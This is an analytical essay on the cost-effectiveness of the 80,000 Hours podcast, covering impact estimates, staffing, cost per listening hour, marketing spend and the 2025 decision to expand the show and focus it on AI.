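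In *Request for input*, Koehler (2022) asked community members how 80,000 Hours had influenced the movement's direction, for better or worse. The answers depend on what people value. If a doctor leaves a malaria programme to work on AI safety after 50 hours of interviews, someone who thinks malaria is the more urgent problem will consider the podcast harmful. But the person who answers the user survey is the doctor, who has presumably come to agree with the podcast.

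## Judging cost-effectiveness and deciding to expand

Judging whether the podcast is worth its cost requires knowing both which careers it changed and what the same money and staff could have achieved in advising or on the job board. 80,000 Hours has published its total spending for each year and, in 2018, an estimate of what that spending had achieved. It doesn't seem to have published a budget for the podcast, and nearly all its statements about cost-effectiveness cover the organisation as a whole.

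### The 2018 estimate

In its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours reported that it had used $3.2 million and 27 years of full-time staff work since 2011. In that time, staff had recorded about 6,000 IASPC points, the weighted count of plan changes they used until 2019. The review reported that 100 points required $45,000 and 0.45 staff-years.

The staff-years figure matches these totals, but the dollar figure doesn't, since $3.2 million divided by 60 is about $53,000. Updated weightings in the appendix may explain the difference. Staff thought the 1/10/100/1,000 scale undervalued the largest changes, so they also calculated totals in which a change rated at 100 counts for 150 points and one rated at 1 counts for 0.7. Using the exact spending that 80,000 Hours gave in the appendix, $3,248,221, the two sets of weightings produce these costs.

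| | Original weightings | Updated weightings |
|---|---|---|
| Points recorded | 5,981 | 7,187 |
| Dollars per 100 points | $54,300 | $45,200 |
| Full-time staff-years per 100 points | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Staff-years including interns, volunteers and freelancers | 0.77 | 0.64 |

So the published estimate seems to combine dollars from the updated weightings with staff-years from the original ones. If it does, a change rated at 100, which is worth 150 updated points, costs about $68,000 rather than $45,000.

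Both figures are small compared with the benefit staff had in mind. The donors and researchers they consulted typically valued getting someone into one of these roles several years sooner at $1 million to $3 million in donations, although staff knew of many criticisms of this method.

The comparison in staff time is much closer. Staff thought the median change rated at 100 gave a top problem at least one extra year of work about as effective as their own, for 0.45 years of their labour. But if Cotra was right that the review overstated the organisation's impact by a factor of two, the gain is only six months of work, barely more than the labour used. Including interns, volunteers and freelancers, the organisation would then have used more labour than it produced. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because staff also expected their past work to keep producing about 1,000 points a year even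 if they cut back drastically. Three years of that would lower the labour used per point by a third.

None of this is strong evidence about the podcast. Staff had recorded about a third of the points before 2017, the year the show launched. They also found that people typically took about a year from joining the newsletter to reporting any plan change, then another two years to reach a rating of 100. At the same pace, a listener who started with the first episode would have reached 100 in mid-2020. The 2018 estimate therefore includes the podcast's costs for its first eighteen months but hardly any of its results.

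Staff estimated the value of hiring one more advisor because advising was the easiest programme to estimate. They expected the hire to take about 2.2 years of labour and $350,000 a year, including the work of finding suitable people to advise, and to produce around 1,000 points, with a range of 300 to 3,000. They made no such estimate for the podcast, and their 2019 plan just assumed that each new episode would bring in at least 300 subscribers.

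They also thought their largest cost was the other work that staff could have been doing. A salary figure for the podcast would leave out that work, such as the articles Wiblin could have written if he hadn't moved to the podcast full time at the start of 2021. He had written the website's two most popular pieces of 2020. Podcast listening rose by half in 2021, while time spent on the website fell by 20%. Wiblin's move explains only some of that fall, because the web team had also lost two other senior people and the burst of traffic from the pandemic had ended.

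### Later judgements

In the November 2020 review published by 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd, then chief executive, wrote that each programme "seems to generate a reasonable number of plan changes". The podcast is one of these programmes, but Todd's summary gives no number of plan changes for it. He had lowered his estimate of plan changes per staff member for 2018 and 2019 by 20%. He expected this ratio to hold steady or fall moderately as the organisation grew, but thought expanding would still be well worth it.

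The core team then grew from 14 to 25 by the end of 2022, and annual costs rose from $3.15 million to $6.66 million. In their review of those two years, staff guessed that the organisation had "continued to see diminishing returns to its impact per staff member per year". When 80,000 Hours asked donors for $1.2 million in late 2023, a reader quoted that guess and asked why expanding the team was still the best plan.

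Staff answered, correctly, that diminishing returns are compatible with a much larger total impact. If ten people produce 20 plan changes a year and another ten would add 12, the average falls from 2 to 1.6 per person, but the second ten may still be worth hiring if 12 plan changes are worth more than those ten people cost. Staff gave no figures for this. They said only that investment in the organisation's growth was still well above the cost-effectiveness bar for similar work.

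When another reader asked for evidence, staff replied that they couldn't share much of their impact data because it contained personal details or came from other people's analyses. In the same discussion, a staff member described what drives podcast engagement as "more mysterious to me" and admitted having trouble predicting it.

When 80,000 Hours posted its 2021–2022 review in March 2023, readers asked for cost-effectiveness figures. Staff had made a "scrappy" internal update to their 2020 analysis and believed that cost-effectiveness per staff member had fallen, but weren't sure by how much. They hadn't prioritised tidying up the update for publication, because donors and potential recruits either gave such analyses little weight or preferred to work from the source material, and because it took staff a long time to agree on figures they could stand behind.

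That is a fair description of a large funder's position. Open Philanthropy had already covered 80% of the general budget in the 2023 round and had its own survey to consult. Someone deciding whether to give $500 can't commission a survey and has to trust that the organisation is cost-effective enough to fund.

### What an hour of listening costs

After 80,000 Hours (2025) posted a summary of its latest review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, divided the organisation's costs by its engagement hours and got $14.9 per hour for 2022 and $18.0 for 2024. These figures use costs for the whole organisation, so they may not match the cost of an hour of podcast listening, even though the podcast provides most of the engagement hours.

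The cost per hour of engagement includes the costs of everything 80,000 Hours does, including advising, headhunting and the job board, but counts only hours spent on content such as the website, podcast, videos and books. An advisor's salary therefore raises the cost per hour, even though calls with that advisor add no hours. The hours also exclude most engagement from paid marketing, although the costs include the advertising.

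80,000 Hours has published staffing figures for each programme up to 2022, but not spending. In 2022 the podcast had the equivalent of two full-time core staff working directly on it, compared with 4.7 for the website and 5.3 for one-on-one services. In an interview released by 80,000 Hours, Harris described the early show as a "two-person organization within the organization", which was still accurate five years after the launch.

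The podcast had about 13% of the staff working directly on programmes in 2022. Assuming it also accounted for 13% of costs gives a crude estimate of about $890,000, or $3.2 for each of its 275,000 listening hours. A reader put that year's marketing budget at $2.65 million, little of which went to the podcast. Excluding marketing from total costs lowers the estimate to about $540,000, or $1.9 per hour. The podcast may have spent more than other teams on freelancers such as audio editors, but even twice the higher estimate would be less than half of Grilo's figure.

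The podcast also produced about 138,000 hours per staff member in 2022, compared with about 25,000 for the website. This fivefold difference doesn't measure their relative value as investments, because the website also directs people to advising and jobs, often after a short visit, and it came first in that year's user survey.

### Paying for reach

Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and sponsorship of YouTube creators. Its newsletter doubled from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later. The results generally met or exceeded staff expectations, but 80,000 Hours also found that a bigger audience can be disappointing.

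Staff decided to cut marketing spending from about $3 million a year to $1 million after an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 showed that attracting promising users cost too much, according to 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025. In March 2023, the only person who had worked on marketing in 2022 had already told readers that people who arrived through marketing were, on average, less interested in the organisation's advice.

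Most of the podcast's new YouTube viewers arrive through recommendations, which cost nothing, so a smaller proportion of them would need to be promising for the effort to be worthwhile than if they came through ads. But staff still have to make the episodes, and the published account of the advertising analysis doesn't cover podcast viewers.

More promising listeners won't necessarily mean more advising either. Applications for advising rose from 2,193 in 2021 to 9,444 in 2024, but advisors held only 1,317 calls in 2024, fewer than in 2022. The advising team was short of staff and had raised the bar for accepting applicants. If Dana applies because of the podcast and gets a call, somebody else probably doesn't. The podcast's contribution is then how much more good comes from advising Dana than would have come from advising the person she displaced. That might be a lot if her 60 hours of listening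 had prepared her unusually well. Staff warned in 2018 that a larger audience wouldn't produce many more plan changes without more advisors. At the start of 2026, the advising team had four people and was aiming for about 300 calls a quarter, about the same rate as before.

### The case for a bigger podcast

In *Changes to the 80k podcast*, Hutchinson wrote in November 2025 that the organisation would invest notably more in the show. One of her two reasons was that the podcast had "had good impact returns". She cited the 45% result from Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, along with the 2024 EA Survey, in which the podcast did about as well as the EA Global conferences at increasing people's ability to have an impact.

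Hutchinson gave no costs, but the staffing figures strengthen her argument. If two people made the programme that Open Philanthropy's respondents cited most often, they probably achieved more per person than most of their colleagues.

The surveys are less useful for predicting what more staff would add. They measured the influence of a small team making a show on many subjects, before it became mostly about AI, and the 2023 survey also predates the move to video. Tripling the output wouldn't necessarily triple the influence, especially if the best guests had already appeared. Hutchinson did have a reason to expect extra staff to help, because Wiblin had been hosting the show while also managing the team and setting its strategy, and had even led the selection of the organisation's new board. She said he had often felt the need to rush episodes out and could usefully spend much more time on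 research and editing.

The other reason was timing. People with no background in AI had to make decisions about it, and 80,000 Hours had been working on the subject for a decade. If Hutchinson is right that people are making these decisions now, waiting two or three years for plan changes to show up in a survey could mean missing most of those decisions. But the same argument would also support expanding the separate video programme.

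She expected about 80% of episodes to be about AI for the foreseeable future. The team also wanted to release more episodes. It released 45 in 2024, and by mid-2025 it had considered releasing up to three a week.

### Listeners object

Several long-time listeners replied that they had heard enough about AI. One had recommended the podcast to dozens of people, but to nobody since the change. Another, who worked in AI and was interested in safety, found the episodes repetitive and had friends outside effective altruism who no longer wanted to listen. Others asked for guests who disagreed with the usual view of AI progress, or for perspectives from outside rich Western countries.

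The most worrying point for the team's own goals came from a listener called Matt, who thought the show risked preaching to people who already agreed with it. Matt couldn't imagine it getting anyone interested in working on AI, because "they'll never listen". Someone who would never choose a three-hour interview about AI might choose one about vaccines, then subscribe and hear about AI later.

These were a few comments on a forum for people in effective altruism, many of whom had presumably heard the case for working on AI long ago. The team may lose little if they stop listening, but it could matter more if they stop recommending the podcast. Audio listening had held up at least until June 2025, but the team can't tell from the total how many new people would have come through friends' recommendations.

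Wiblin defended the change of strategy, partly by pointing to the new audience on YouTube. But he agreed with Matt that general interest mattered, and conceded that "we've swung too far away from what people like about the show". He said he had independently begun to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive, and that he needed more unexpected guests and a wider range of topics. Hutchinson told another listener that the team would still occasionally make episodes like its earlier ones on running and evaluating development programmes, but less often than before. So Wiblin's concession affected the choice of guests and topics more than the focus on AI.

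### Ten staff and a vacancy

According to 80,000 Hours' update for late 2025, seven of its 50 primary staff worked on the podcast, and further hiring would bring the team to ten. The recruits included two hosts, a content specialist and a creative producer. Two long-standing contractors also became staff, so part of the increase came from reclassifying existing workers.

At the 2018 estimate of 0.45 staff-years per 100 points, a podcast team of ten would need about 22 changes rated at 100 every year, or the same number of points from smaller changes, to match the organisation's old average. The whole organisation recorded ten changes at that level in 2018, a record at the time. This is only an illustration, because staff retired the points in 2019 and never set the podcast such a target. If each of these changes is worth a year of staff time, as 80,000 Hours believed, ten a year would be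 enough to make up for the team's own labour, but not for the help it gets from the 15 people in operations.

The points also leave out help with listeners' current jobs, such as the civil servant's better rule, which might justify a good part of someone's salary. To count this help, the team would need to learn how often it happens and whether the episode made a difference.

In August 2026, De Santis (2026) advertised three more jobs on what was by then the studio team, with London salaries of £78,000 to £113,000. At those rates, ten people would cost between £780,000 and £1.13 million a year, before taxes, equipment and rent. That would be about £1.40 to £2.00 per audience hour at the show's mid-2025 rate of 560,000 hours a year.

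The person hired to evaluate episodes would also manage written pieces for the team's Substack newsletter, plan new formats, help sort through potential guests and look after the podcast's web pages. If the five duties took equal time, evaluation would get one day a week. The studio team may also get help from a strategic analysis lead, whom 80,000 Hours had hired by September 2025 to study the impact of all its programmes full time.
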